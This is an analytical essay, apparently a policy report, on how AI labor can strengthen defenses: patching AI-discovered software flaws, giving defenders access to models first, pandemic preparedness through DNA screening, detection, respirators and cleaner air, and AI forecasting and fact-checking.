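For every additional flaw that maintainers patched, Claude models produced 28 new candidates. The share of reported flaws with a patch did double, from 6 to 12 percent. But maintainers were patching only about 100 a month, and at that pace they would need almost four years to work through the reports already sent. (Some of those reports need no patch, because they are duplicates or describe bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix.)

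The harshest assessment is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), in which Garrity counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. Garrity also found that the ledger had gained just 15 fixes since early September, while the number of candidate flaws grew by nearly 12,000.

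The German technology site KIberblick compared these figures with Anthropic's own in *Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, including those whose maintainers never replied to the report. The ledger lists only 217 of these as "fixed". By the dashboard's measure, the total rose by 208 between early September and November, from 421 to 629, instead of by 15. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and KIberblick thought this explained the critique's sharp tone. Garrity's main criticism still holds, because even the higher figure leaves nearly nine in ten reported flaws without a known patch.

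Garrity also noticed that duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,670 in two months. He had warned that the longer findings waited, the more likely somebody else was to find them first. Such overlap helps defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but only because the model treats a known flaw as harmless. While a flaw is unpatched, overlap means that an attacker with a similar tool will probably find it too.

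Additional AI labor could therefore do more good checking and fixing flaws than finding more of them. KIberblick runs a small scanning project that checks every finding and documents how to reproduce it before contacting a maintainer. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent. These figures are self-reported and come from a very small sample, and the projects may have been unusually responsive. But if careful preparation explains even part of the difference, a thousand checked reports could lead to more fixes than several thousand raw ones.

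### Whether software became safer in 2026

Glasswing accounts for a small part of a surge in reported vulnerabilities. The usual measure is the CVE list, a public catalog that gives each known vulnerability its own number. KIberblick reported in *100.000 CVEs* (2026) that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker counted slightly fewer, but still twice its total for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the new entries to people using AI to search for flaws.

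Microsoft's monthly updates grew even faster. In October the company fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Attackers were already using one of them. Microsoft attributed the high number of discoveries to language models. It fixed another 1,093 flaws in November, bringing the year's total to more than 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier, it had been fixing about 100 a month.

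These numbers show that AI makes finding and fixing flaws much faster at a company with the staff to handle the results. They don't measure how much safer Microsoft's customers are, which depends on how many flaws remain, how many customers installed the fixes and whether attackers would otherwise have found the same flaws.

VulnCheck found that attackers use only about 1.4 percent of cataloged flaws. That share has stayed level, but the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with the number cataloged. If the share was also 1.4 percent in 2025, the increase was from roughly 670 exploited flaws to 1,400.

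Other counts also went up, though by less:

- Entries in the CVE list rose 105 percent from a year earlier, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37 percent. These are figures from Cisco's security researchers, as reported by Hinton (2026) in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.
- Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. That is about two-thirds more per month.

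The counts differ because each organization has its own standard for what to include. The government list, for example, had none of the OpenEMR flaws that attackers used against VulnCheck's decoys.

Exploitation could rise even if defensive AI labor is working, since attackers also have AI and might have done far more damage if defenders had not been searching. The low number of attacks on flaws that AI discovered is also ambiguous. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two, perhaps because maintainers fixed the others in time or because attackers never wanted them.

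Counting flaws also treats them as equally important. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that real attacks concentrate on a small set of high-impact flaws. Repairing a thousand flaws that no attacker would use protects people less than repairing one in a program that hospitals everywhere connect to the internet.

A better test would be to search each new version of an important program with the same model and the same computing budget. If each serious flaw takes more computing to find than the last, defenders are using up the supply of flaws, and attackers will find their work harder too. Cisco's researchers predict something similar, that the surge will level off once AI has worked through old code. The test would also have to measure how many machines run the repaired version, because Anthropic warns that a patch in its count may not be widely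 installed.

### Giving defenders the stronger models first

Because models that find flaws can also help criminals, developers have begun to control who gets them. Differential access means giving defenders more of a model's security abilities, or giving them earlier, than potential attackers. There are three broad approaches:

- **Promote access.** For abilities that carry little risk, the developer makes the model widely available and helps important defenders adopt it, for instance with credits or training.
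- **Manage access.** For riskier abilities, the developer checks who the users are, limits what each can do and monitors their use.
- **Deny by default.** For the most dangerous abilities, only a few carefully vetted defenders can use the model. They might work in a supervised environment, or run security tests on behalf of everyone else.

Whether to give a defender access to a model depends on how powerful the model is, how securely the defender can handle it and how many other people the defender protects. A company whose software runs on a billion machines is a better candidate than one that protects only its own office.

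Glasswing began close to the deny-by-default end. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offers managed access by lifting some safeguards for security professionals with a legitimate purpose. OpenAI's trusted-access program similarly gives verified defenders fewer restrictions on security work. In August Anthropic added an arrangement in between, which The Next Web described in *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Business customers can have Claude Mythos 5 scan their code and see its findings, but they can't direct the model. Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security.

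All of these programs give defenders a temporary lead. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that freely downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months. If a maintainer learns of a flaw on the first day of a four-month lead, two weeks for the patch plus the median of 107 days for installation comes to 121 days, or about four months. Roughly half of the affected systems could therefore still be vulnerable when attackers get a comparable model. This timeline leaves no room for the flaw to wait in a queue, as most of Glasswing's candidates have.

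A developer that releases a model for download has fewer options, because it can't supervise how people use their copies. It can leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data, but as Murphy and Stone point out, the skills a model needs to understand and write code also help it find and exploit flaws. It can't remove those skills without ruining the product, so filtering the training data is no substitute for fixing software flaws.

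### Proving that code does what it should

Defenders could escape this race if software were released without exploitable flaws. Ordinary testing can't guarantee that, because it tries only some of the possible inputs. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and testing all of them at a trillion per second would take about 10^19 years.

In formal verification, a programmer writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what the code must and must not do, and then proves mathematically that the code meets it for every possible input. For a bank transfer, the proof might have to show that every transfer keeps the combined balance of the two accounts the same and leaves neither account below zero. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step of the proof.

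Writing such proofs has long been too laborious for most software, so AI labor could make a big difference. If an AI system writes the proof, nobody has to trust the system's judgment, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. People still have to trust the checker and the hardware, and make sure that the specification is what they want. For example, a proof that transfers preserve the total balance would be valid even for a program that lets strangers make transfers from your account.

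In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) argued that cybersecurity will strongly favor defenders in the end. He accepted that if only an attacker had a superintelligent bug finder, the attacker would find many flaws at first. But if everyone has good tools for finding bugs and verifying code, developers can run them on each new version and remove the flaws before release, leaving nothing for an attacker with the same tools to find. Buterin also pointed to better sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it exposes less of the computer. He also cited a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, but his source was an AI-generated survey, so this evidence deserves little weight.

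Buterin admitted that he was more optimistic than most cybersecurity experts, and he expected two kinds of flaws to persist. Some arise because human intentions are complicated and hard to specify. Others will remain in software that isn't critical to security, because companies will use cheaper programming to write more code instead of safer code. He thought neither kind would matter for the systems that keep people alive.

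The second exception is easier to accept than the first. A hospital's software is a critical system that has to control which staff can see which records, including in an emergency when the usual doctor is absent. The rules for this reflect human intentions that are hard to write down. Verification would be more useful for narrower parts of the software, such as the code that reads incoming messages or keeps one program from tampering with another, because people can agree on a short specification for them.

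Buterin's argument is therefore strongest for a small core of critical software. There it fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition for defenders to win, which is that they remove flaws faster than new ones appear. This makes verified replacements for widely used components an attractive use of AI labor for funders. Unlike a scan, a proof doesn't have to be repeated each time a stronger bug finder comes out, as long as the code and specification stay the same.

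### Organizations that are slow to update

A verified program protects only the people who switch to it, and many organizations keep running old software for years. Murphy and Stone argue that these "trailing-edge organizations," which also have too few security staff and struggle to install updates promptly, will gain least from defensive AI. A company such as Google can start a project based on a new defensive technique almost at once, while a trailing-edge firm hasn't yet adopted the old ones. Murphy and Stone cite British government figures showing that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

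Many of these firms have escaped serious attacks because attackers had too few skilled people to target them. AI changes this even if the firm's security stays the same. Suppose an attack on a small manufacturer costs $10,000 in skilled labor and brings in $4,000 on average. A criminal would lose money on it, but if AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the attack becomes profitable. Murphy and Stone add that AI will let attackers act sooner after a flaw becomes known, so matching today's best defenders would no longer be enough.

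Their 2025 paper is a forecast, and the 2026 figures only partly test it. Moody's analysts also expect smaller companies to become worthwhile targets as attacks get cheaper, but they reported that high computing costs and restricted access to the best models were still limiting large automated campaigns.

Differential access can widen this gap. More dangerous models require more careful users, which rules out the organizations with the weakest security. Access wouldn't help them much anyway, since a firm that can't keep up with existing updates has little use for a list of new flaws.

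Organizations that are slow to install updates gain more when someone else does the work. A cloud provider can repair a service once for all its customers, and a phone maker can install updates automatically. AI labor could help vendors test updates on many different setups, so that customers feel safe installing them without weeks of their own trials. It could also help move old programs to maintained services. Anthropic also recommends basic measures, such as secure default settings and two-factor authentication, because they give some protection before a patch arrives.

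Some of the delay comes from weak incentives rather than a shortage of labor. A company that loses its customers' data rarely pays for all the harm to them, so it may rationally spend too little on preventing the loss. Murphy and Stone found that firms tend to raise their security spending sharply only after a successful attack. Cheap AI labor lowers the price of protection, but a firm that sees no reason to buy it may still put it off unless governments or insurers give it one.

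## Using AI labor to defend against engineered pandemics

Unlike software repairs, most defenses against a pandemic are physical things that people have to make, deliver and install, and some also need medical trials or new laws. OpenAI pointed out in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing and public trust. AI labor can therefore help with some defenses much more than others. It could do much of the technical work of screening DNA orders but very little of the work of supplying masks.

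The threat may be growing quickly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that builds early-warning systems and tests AI models for biological risks, reported in *Building a three day early warning* that leading models now outscore every human expert it has tested in that expert's own field. A high test score doesn't prove that a model could guide a beginner through laboratory work. The Hewlett Foundation is paying $3.4 million for a study of how closely test scores are connected to that ability, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026).

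Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity program at Coefficient Giving, presented a plan for such threats in October 2025, in an interview with 80,000 Hours and an essay, *The Four Pillars*. The pillars are protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. He would rather prevent an attack, and most of his budget goes to prevention. The pillars are a backup, meant to keep people alive and power plants running while scientists look for a cure.

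### Why funders want defenses that work against any pathogen

One way to prepare is to list the dangerous pathogens, rank them and develop a vaccine or drug for each. Snyder-Beattie thinks this approach is good for natural diseases but would fail against a determined attacker, who can choose something that isn't on the list. Most lists would have left out mirror bacteria, for example. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and immune systems might not recognize them. An attacker might also get around an existing countermeasure. The Soviet weapons program, for instance, worked on plague that resisted many antibiotics.

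Preparing for one pathogen at a time is also expensive. After September 11, 2001, the United States spent more than $1 billion on enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. Snyder-Beattie estimates that an attacker would need to spend between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth as much.

General defenses rely on limits that all pathogens share. A pathogen has to enter the body before it can do harm, and it has to spread widely to cause a catastrophe. The lungs are the hardest route to protect because they have a huge surface area and people can't stop breathing for long. Even a new pathogen has these limits, so Snyder-Beattie thinks a defender who is willing to pay can protect most people, even though attacking is much cheaper.

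The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has adopted the same preference. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba explained that the foundation will prioritize defenses that don't depend on which pathogen is involved, because AI could help people create many kinds of biological threat.

Physical defenses such as stockpiled masks are also hard to turn into attacks, whereas an attacker might learn something from a study of how vaccines fail.

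### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones, and check who the customer is, before shipping. Comparing sequences with a list can miss a new design that is dangerous but doesn't closely resemble anything on it, a weakness Snyder-Beattie sees in all lists. Fourth Eon Biosecurity therefore builds software that screens sequences by what they are likely to do. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments* reports that Fourth Eon and another screening organization, SecureDNA, are using GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, at OpenAI's expense.

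Snyder-Beattie expects AI to favor the screeners in the long run, because recognizing a dangerous design should be easier than creating one. This is plausible but far from certain, since it can be hard to predict what a sequence does in a living body. The prediction also depends on screeners having tools as good as the designers' and the money to run them.

AI labor can improve screening software quickly, because developers can test each version on sequences whose effects they already know. But a customer refused by companies that screen can still order from one that doesn't. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, recommends that the United States require screening of every order longer than 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. It also recommends requiring companies to verify their customers and report those who fail the check, and using treaties to extend the system abroad.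 Better software makes it cheaper for companies to comply with such a law, but legislators still have to pass it.

### Detecting an outbreak early

Doctors usually discover a new disease when several patients have symptoms that standard tests can't explain. They send a sample to a public health laboratory, which sequences the genetic material in it. This worked well in Wuhan, where scientists sequenced the Covid virus within two weeks of the first cluster of cases. But early in the pandemic, doctors in Seattle sent patients home without a test because it was flu season. A virus that causes no symptoms for years could escape notice for much longer, as HIV did for decades.

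Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a pathogen without waiting for symptoms and without anyone choosing what to look for. SecureBio uses it on nasal swabs and on wastewater from more than 20 places in the United States. In one Missouri city, its researchers found influenza C at about the same level as influenza A, although doctors had thought influenza C too rare to test for.

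In 2025 Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of the year the system would be able to detect a new virus before it had infected 1 percent of a population. He called that "not very good". His target is 0.1 percent. If cases doubled every three days, detection at that level would give about a month's warning before most people were infected. Reaching the target by sequencing alone would take roughly ten times as much sequencing.

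Faster results would help too. The OpenAI Foundation has given SecureBio $17.2 million to cut the time between taking a sample and getting a usable result from 14 days to three. Suppose cases double every three days and someone collects the sample that reveals the outbreak when 0.1 percent of people have been infected. With a 14-day delay, about 2.5 percent have been infected by the time the alarm is raised, compared with 0.2 percent with a three-day delay. At that rate of spread, saving 11 days helps as much as making the system 13 times more sensitive, though it would make little difference for a virus that stays hidden for years.

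SecureBio already uses AI to examine suspicious sequences, but it expects most further gains in speed to come from operational improvements that need little new research, such as faster sample transport and automated laboratory preparation. AI programmers can help with one part of this, the software that processes the data. The cost of sequencing supplies is also a limit. The laboratory could handle more than 80 samples a week but has been running well below that because the supplies are so expensive.

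### Protective equipment

Snyder-Beattie's favorite piece of equipment is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable silicone mask with replaceable filters. A typical one keeps out 99 percent of particles, which cuts exposure 100-fold. It works for six months without new filters and lasts 10 to 20 years in storage. If the mask also filters exhaled air, exposure between two wearers falls 10,000-fold (100 × 100), which Snyder-Beattie thinks would stop even measles.

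The 10,000-fold figure holds only if nobody takes their mask off. If two colleagues spend 5 percent of their time together unmasked, over lunch, and the risk is otherwise constant, their exposure falls only about 20-fold, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from lunch. Better filters would barely change this, but eating separately or cleaning the lunchroom air would help a lot. Respirators also make speech harder to understand, collect moisture and fit badly over beards. When Snyder-Beattie gave the interview, he hadn't yet worn one for a full working week.

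Snyder-Beattie would start by providing respirators for the people who run power plants, water systems and hospitals while everyone else stays home. *The Four Pillars* cites studies that estimate there are 12 to 45 million of these workers in the United States. Respirators now cost roughly $20 to $80 each, but Snyder-Beattie is fairly confident that large orders and simpler designs could lower the price to $10. At that price, 30 million respirators would cost $300 million, or 50 cents per worker per year over a shelf life of 20 years.

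AI could help simplify the design and plan deliveries, but the respirators already work, and the main obstacle is the lack of a buyer. In 2025 Snyder-Beattie knew of no large government order apart from one by the US Department of Defense. A foundation could pay for a stockpile now, without waiting for better AI.

### Cleaner indoor air

People can't wear masks all the time, so they also need rooms with few pathogens in the air. Filters remove pathogens as a fan pushes air through a dense mat of fibers. Germicidal ultraviolet light damages microbes as they float past a lamp. The most promising kind, far-UVC, barely penetrates skin, so the lamps can run while people are in the room. Snyder-Beattie wants more research on ultraviolet light and wider use of it, but doubts that anyone could install it everywhere within two years.

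For an emergency, he is more interested in glycol vapors, which theaters use to make fog. In the 1940s, researchers tested them in military barracks and found that they reduced airborne pathogens by up to 10,000-fold. He considers that close to a best case and expects a reduction of about 30-fold in a real building, where fresh air keeps carrying the vapor away. The United States already makes enough of one such chemical, triethylene glycol, to treat all its industrial floor space and some homes. The vapors appear very safe to breathe, though he wants more research on long exposure.

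Snyder-Beattie has also looked into whether households could build their own clean rooms. About 60 percent of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a high-grade filter, and people might be able to make the filters from insulation. So far, this has been shown to work only in theory. He proposes spending $5 million to $10 million a year to test whether randomly chosen people could convert a building within two weeks, using a guidebook or an AI assistant.

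AI is better suited to this work than to making masks. It could model how air moves through different buildings, design experiments and adapt instructions to the materials in a particular house. But someone still has to run the trials in occupied rooms, and better software can't establish how years of exposure affect the lungs. Building owners then have to pay for the equipment and have electricians install it, which many won't do unless building codes require it.

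### Vaccines and treatments

Snyder-Beattie expects a vaccine or drug to end a severe pandemic, but either is likely to arrive late. The Covid vaccines took almost a year. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) wants to have vaccines against new threats within 100 days, and OpenAI announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it is giving CEPI access to GPT-Rosalind. Even 100 days may be too slow. Snyder-Beattie points out that the omicron variant of Covid infected about 80 percent of China's population within six weeks.

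AI can help most by speeding up the design of countermeasures. Snyder-Beattie imagines a system that takes the genetic sequence of a new pathogen, identifies the molecular machines the pathogen needs, designs many molecules that would jam them, and drops the candidates that look toxic or hard to manufacture. The idea rests on what he calls the wrench hypothesis, that anything able to copy itself has delicate parts that some molecule can break. He considers the hypothesis speculative, and he didn't think such a system was achievable within two and a half years.

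Biology also needs data that AI can't obtain by reasoning. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, contrast biology with mathematics, where researchers can verify some breakthroughs without collecting new data. They expect many advances against disease to need fresh observations as well as better models. About 90 percent of drug candidates fail in clinical trials. One project they describe will collect open data on how the body absorbs and distributes drugs, so that models might predict some of those failures earlier.

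Suppose designing a vaccine takes 20 of the 100 days, and testing it on people and manufacturing it take the other 80. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the vaccine still takes 82 days. Some Covid vaccines needed more than 200 components from many countries, which would be hard to gather if a pandemic left factories and ports short of workers. Governments can save time by building spare production capacity and agreeing on rules for emergency trials before a pandemic starts.

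### Could these defenses stop measles?

The layers don't each have to be perfect, because together they may stop a disease that no single one could. Buterin roughly estimated their combined effect in 2025, while arguing that such defenses could discourage a hostile AI from attacking. His estimate uses the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. The basic reproduction number, *R*₀, applies when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. If defenses push the reproduction number below 1, each round of cases is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

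Buterin supposed that better air would cut transmission 4-fold, that it would fall another 3-fold if infected people learned immediately that they should quarantine, and that strengthening the immune defenses of the airways would cut it another 1.5-fold. Together these make an 18-fold reduction (4 × 3 × 1.5), which he gave as "perhaps 10-20x". He concluded that no existing airborne disease could then spread, "even measles".

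Buterin's conclusion holds only near the top of his range. For measles, *R*₀ is usually put at 12 to 18. An 18-fold cut lowers it to between 0.67 and 1, just enough to stop cases from growing. A 10-fold cut, the bottom of his range, leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would still spread.

Defenses that slowed an outbreak without stopping it would still give people more time to respond. A single case would lead to about 760,000 new cases in the fifth round of infection if each person infected 15 others, but about eight if each infected 1.5.

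The estimate also assumes that everyone is protected. If a measure reaches a share *c* of the situations in which people infect each other, and cuts transmission *k*-fold there, the fraction of transmission that remains is 1 − *c* + *c*/*k*. If clean air cuts transmission 4-fold but reaches only half of those situations, 62.5 percent of transmission remains, which is a 1.6-fold cut overall. The table applies the same coverage to all three measures.

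| Share of situations each measure reaches | Combined cut | Measles, starting at 12 to 18 | A virus starting at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.9-fold | 4.2 to 6.3 | 1.04 |
| 80 percent | 7.3-fold | 1.6 to 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 90 percent | 11-fold | 1.1 to 1.6 | 0.27 |
| 100 percent | 18-fold | 0.67 to 1.0 | 0.17 |

Measles keeps spreading even at 90 percent coverage, but a virus that each infected person would otherwise pass to three others on average almost stops spreading at 50 percent. Partial adoption would therefore be well worth having against a less contagious disease.

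Coverage also matters more than the strength of the equipment. No air cleaner can cut overall transmission 4-fold if more than a quarter of infections happen in places without one. Even if glycol vapor cut infections 30-fold wherever people used it, the treated rooms would need to be where 78 percent of infections would happen without the vapor for the overall cut to reach 4-fold.

The table is calculated as if each measure reaches a random share of situations, but the same careful or wealthy people may adopt all three. If half of all transmission gets every measure and the other half gets none, the combined cut is 1.9-fold instead of 2.9-fold. The cut would be even smaller for unprotected people who mostly meet each other.

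Multiplying the three factors is also questionable, because two measures may prevent the same infections. Suppose 80 of every 100 infections happen in shared buildings such as offices, and 20 happen at home. Cleaner air prevents 75 of the 80, leaving 25 infections overall, a 4-fold cut. Testing keeps infected people away from the office but not from their families, so it prevents 67 of the 80 and leaves 33 overall, a 3-fold cut. Together they leave about one infection in the shared buildings and all 20 at home. That is roughly a 5-fold cut, not the 12-fold cut that multiplication predicts. Adding the immune measure raises it to about 7-fold, which is not enough to stop measles from spreading.

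In this example, the next dollar should go to something that works at home, such as a bedroom air filter. Measures that cover each other's gaps can protect people better than multiplying their separate effects would predict. But measures can also fail together. Snyder-Beattie admits his plan isn't designed for a biological attack combined with nuclear war, which would destroy the infrastructure that several of the defenses need.

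Two of Buterin's three factors also depend on technology that isn't in general use. No device yet routinely alerts people to an infection within hours, and testing cuts transmission only if infected people can afford to stay home. Immune enhancement is still a research project. According to its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave the drug company Exscientia $2.3 million to work on drugs that activate part of the body's natural antiviral response.

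### What funders are paying for

The OpenAI Foundation is one of the largest new funders. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) announced that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in areas including disease research, jobs and AI resilience. This includes early spending from a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. Only part of the money is for biodefense. Zaremba later reported that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants, but these also cover computer security, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Mahajan and Trefethen's open health data program, worth more than $125 million, is separate and mainly concerns ordinary medicine.

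The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes a dedicated organization that the British government is setting up. It will begin with early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments. The OECD's *OpenAI Invests in Valthos to Counter AI-Driven Biosecurity Threats* (2025) reports that private investors have backed Valthos, a start-up that makes software to detect and counter biological threats. OpenAI has also made much smaller grants to 14 organizations, one of which will work on sharing information about AI-related biological risks across borders. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* gives the total for these grants.

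| Funder | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | AI Biosecurity Lab, through computing, model credits and technical support | Up to £200 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Resilience grants in four areas, including biodefense | More than $130 million |
| OpenAI, Founders Fund and Lux Capital | Valthos | $30 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Faster detection at SecureBio | $17.2 million |
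| Open Philanthropy | Earlier expansion of SecureBio's sequencing | $3.43 million |
| OpenAI | Grants to 14 organizations, not all for biodefense | $1 million in total, plus up to $1 million in model credits each |

These amounts shouldn't be added together, because the SecureBio grant is probably part of the $130 million and some of the support isn't cash. Snyder-Beattie's essay gives a sense of the funding still needed. It puts the cost of the first three pillars at less than $1 billion by the end of 2027, including up to $500 million for American workers' respirators and less than about $100 million a year for detection.

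Zaremba names protective equipment and indoor air cleaning among the technologies that need strengthening, but the largest biodefense project in the table starts with detection and medicine. Two-thirds of its possible funding is in-kind support from AI companies. Researchers can use model credits to design a vaccine or analyze a sample, but manufacturing respirators requires cash.

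## Using AI labor to protect public judgment and cooperation

Forethought and others propose tools that help people anticipate events, check what they hear and reach agreements. These tools are meant to reduce structural risk, the risk of harm from AI's effects on competition, power, work and public knowledge. Vaccines and software patches do little against this kind of risk.

In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra doubted that AI would be good at this work by default. She named epistemics (finding out what is true), moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design as areas where AI might lag, because success in them takes a long time to recognize and is therefore hard to train for. It may take ten years, for example, to learn whether a treaty was wise. The evidence so far fits her expectation fairly well. The best results are in forecasting, fact-checking and mediating group discussions, where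 developers can get a score within days or weeks.

### Forecasting

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary frontier model inside a program that leads it through a long research process, as Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards anything outdated or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

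Good forecasts could give governments time to prepare for a new technology. Forethought adds that an AI system with a strong forecasting record might bring rivals' expectations closer. Two countries that trusted the same forecast would be less likely to overestimate each other and race as a result.

The main test of AI forecasting is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have exceptional records of prediction. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* reported that one system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on this benchmark, though it trailed market prices on a harder set of questions. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had also matched them. Cassi's ranked above the superforecasters'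 median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events where looking up past statistics helps less.

One weakness of the comparison is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasting, but the institute also acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

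Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, so a program could do well on market questions by repeating it. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given. None reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, a test with a 5 percent error rate would pick out about 26 of the 527 as different from the market even if all of them were exactly as good. Matching superforecasters on these questions therefore doesn't show that a system's forecasts contain any information beyond the market price.

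Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest between bots and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Picking the right bots still matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 finished 12 points behind. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

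AI forecasters are therefore good enough for a ministry or a foundation to use now, at least on questions like those in the contests. The questions that matter most for structural risk are harder to score, because nobody will know for years whether, for example, a forecast about governments losing control of their economies was accurate. A warning also can't help unless someone acts on it.

### Fact-checking

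The best evidence on fact-checking comes from Community Notes, the correction system on X (formerly Twitter) that Buterin praised. Users write and rate the notes, and an algorithm predicts each rating from how generous the rater is and how well the note fits the rater's political leaning. A note's helpfulness score is based on the approval that these two factors don't explain. A note that only one side likes therefore scores poorly, even if many people on that side like it.

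Since September 2025, outsiders have been able to run AI programs that propose notes, while people still decide which ones appear by rating them. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one for three months. One language model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The program published 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings.

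| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Notes that X showed to everyone | 13.1 percent | 18.0 percent |
| Notes that ended up rated not helpful | 1.1 percent | 4.1 percent |
| Average helpfulness score from people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Favorable or mixed ratings that credited good sources | 58.2 percent | 51.2 percent |
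| Unfavorable or mixed ratings that called the note unnecessary | 36.6 percent | 25.7 percent |

X showed fewer of the AI notes, but the AI writer started late because it could see a post only after enough users had flagged it. The algorithm also gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored somewhat higher.

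The paper accurately describes the AI notes as more acceptable across the political spectrum, but their advantage was much smaller among right-leaning raters. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), it was about 0.01 for that group and about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters. The program also tended to correct jokes and opinions as if they were factual claims. It did best on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. That last result is unfortunate because faked images and video are one of the main reasons to want AI fact-checkers.

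AI now writes a large share of the Community Notes shown on X. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the daily number of notes shown rose 86 percent after AI writers arrived. In June 2026 the company's own AI writer produced 52 percent of the notes shown but used only 22 percent of the raters' effort. It saves raters' effort by skipping posts that are unlikely to earn a successful note and by deleting its own notes when the first ratings are poor.

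A note can only limit the sharing that happens after it appears. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell 46 percent once a post had a note. If half the reposts a post would get without a note have already happened by then, the note prevents 23 percent of the total. If four-fifths have, it prevents 9 percent. Speed therefore matters a lot, and AI writers can now see posts earlier than Li and Bakker's could. The median post is about three hours old in the largest feed available to AI writers and ten hours old in the smallest.

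More AI labor can't replace the volunteers who rate the notes. More than half of the notes without a verdict have fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum a note needs before X will show it. Volunteers may also write fewer notes as AI writes more. Of the posts with a successful note, 42 percent have notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI note, but some volunteers may have stopped writing notes. That would be a loss, because another 30 percent of those posts have notes only from people.

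SpaceXAI now runs both the platform and the AI that writes half of the notes shown there. It has published the AI's code, and anyone can inspect the scoring algorithm. Raters can still reject any note, but they can approve only corrections that have been proposed.

### Mediating a discussion

AI can also help a group find a statement that most of its members accept. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants write their opinions, and one language model drafts many group statements. A second model predicts how strongly each participant would endorse each draft. The participants criticize the winning draft, and the system revises it.

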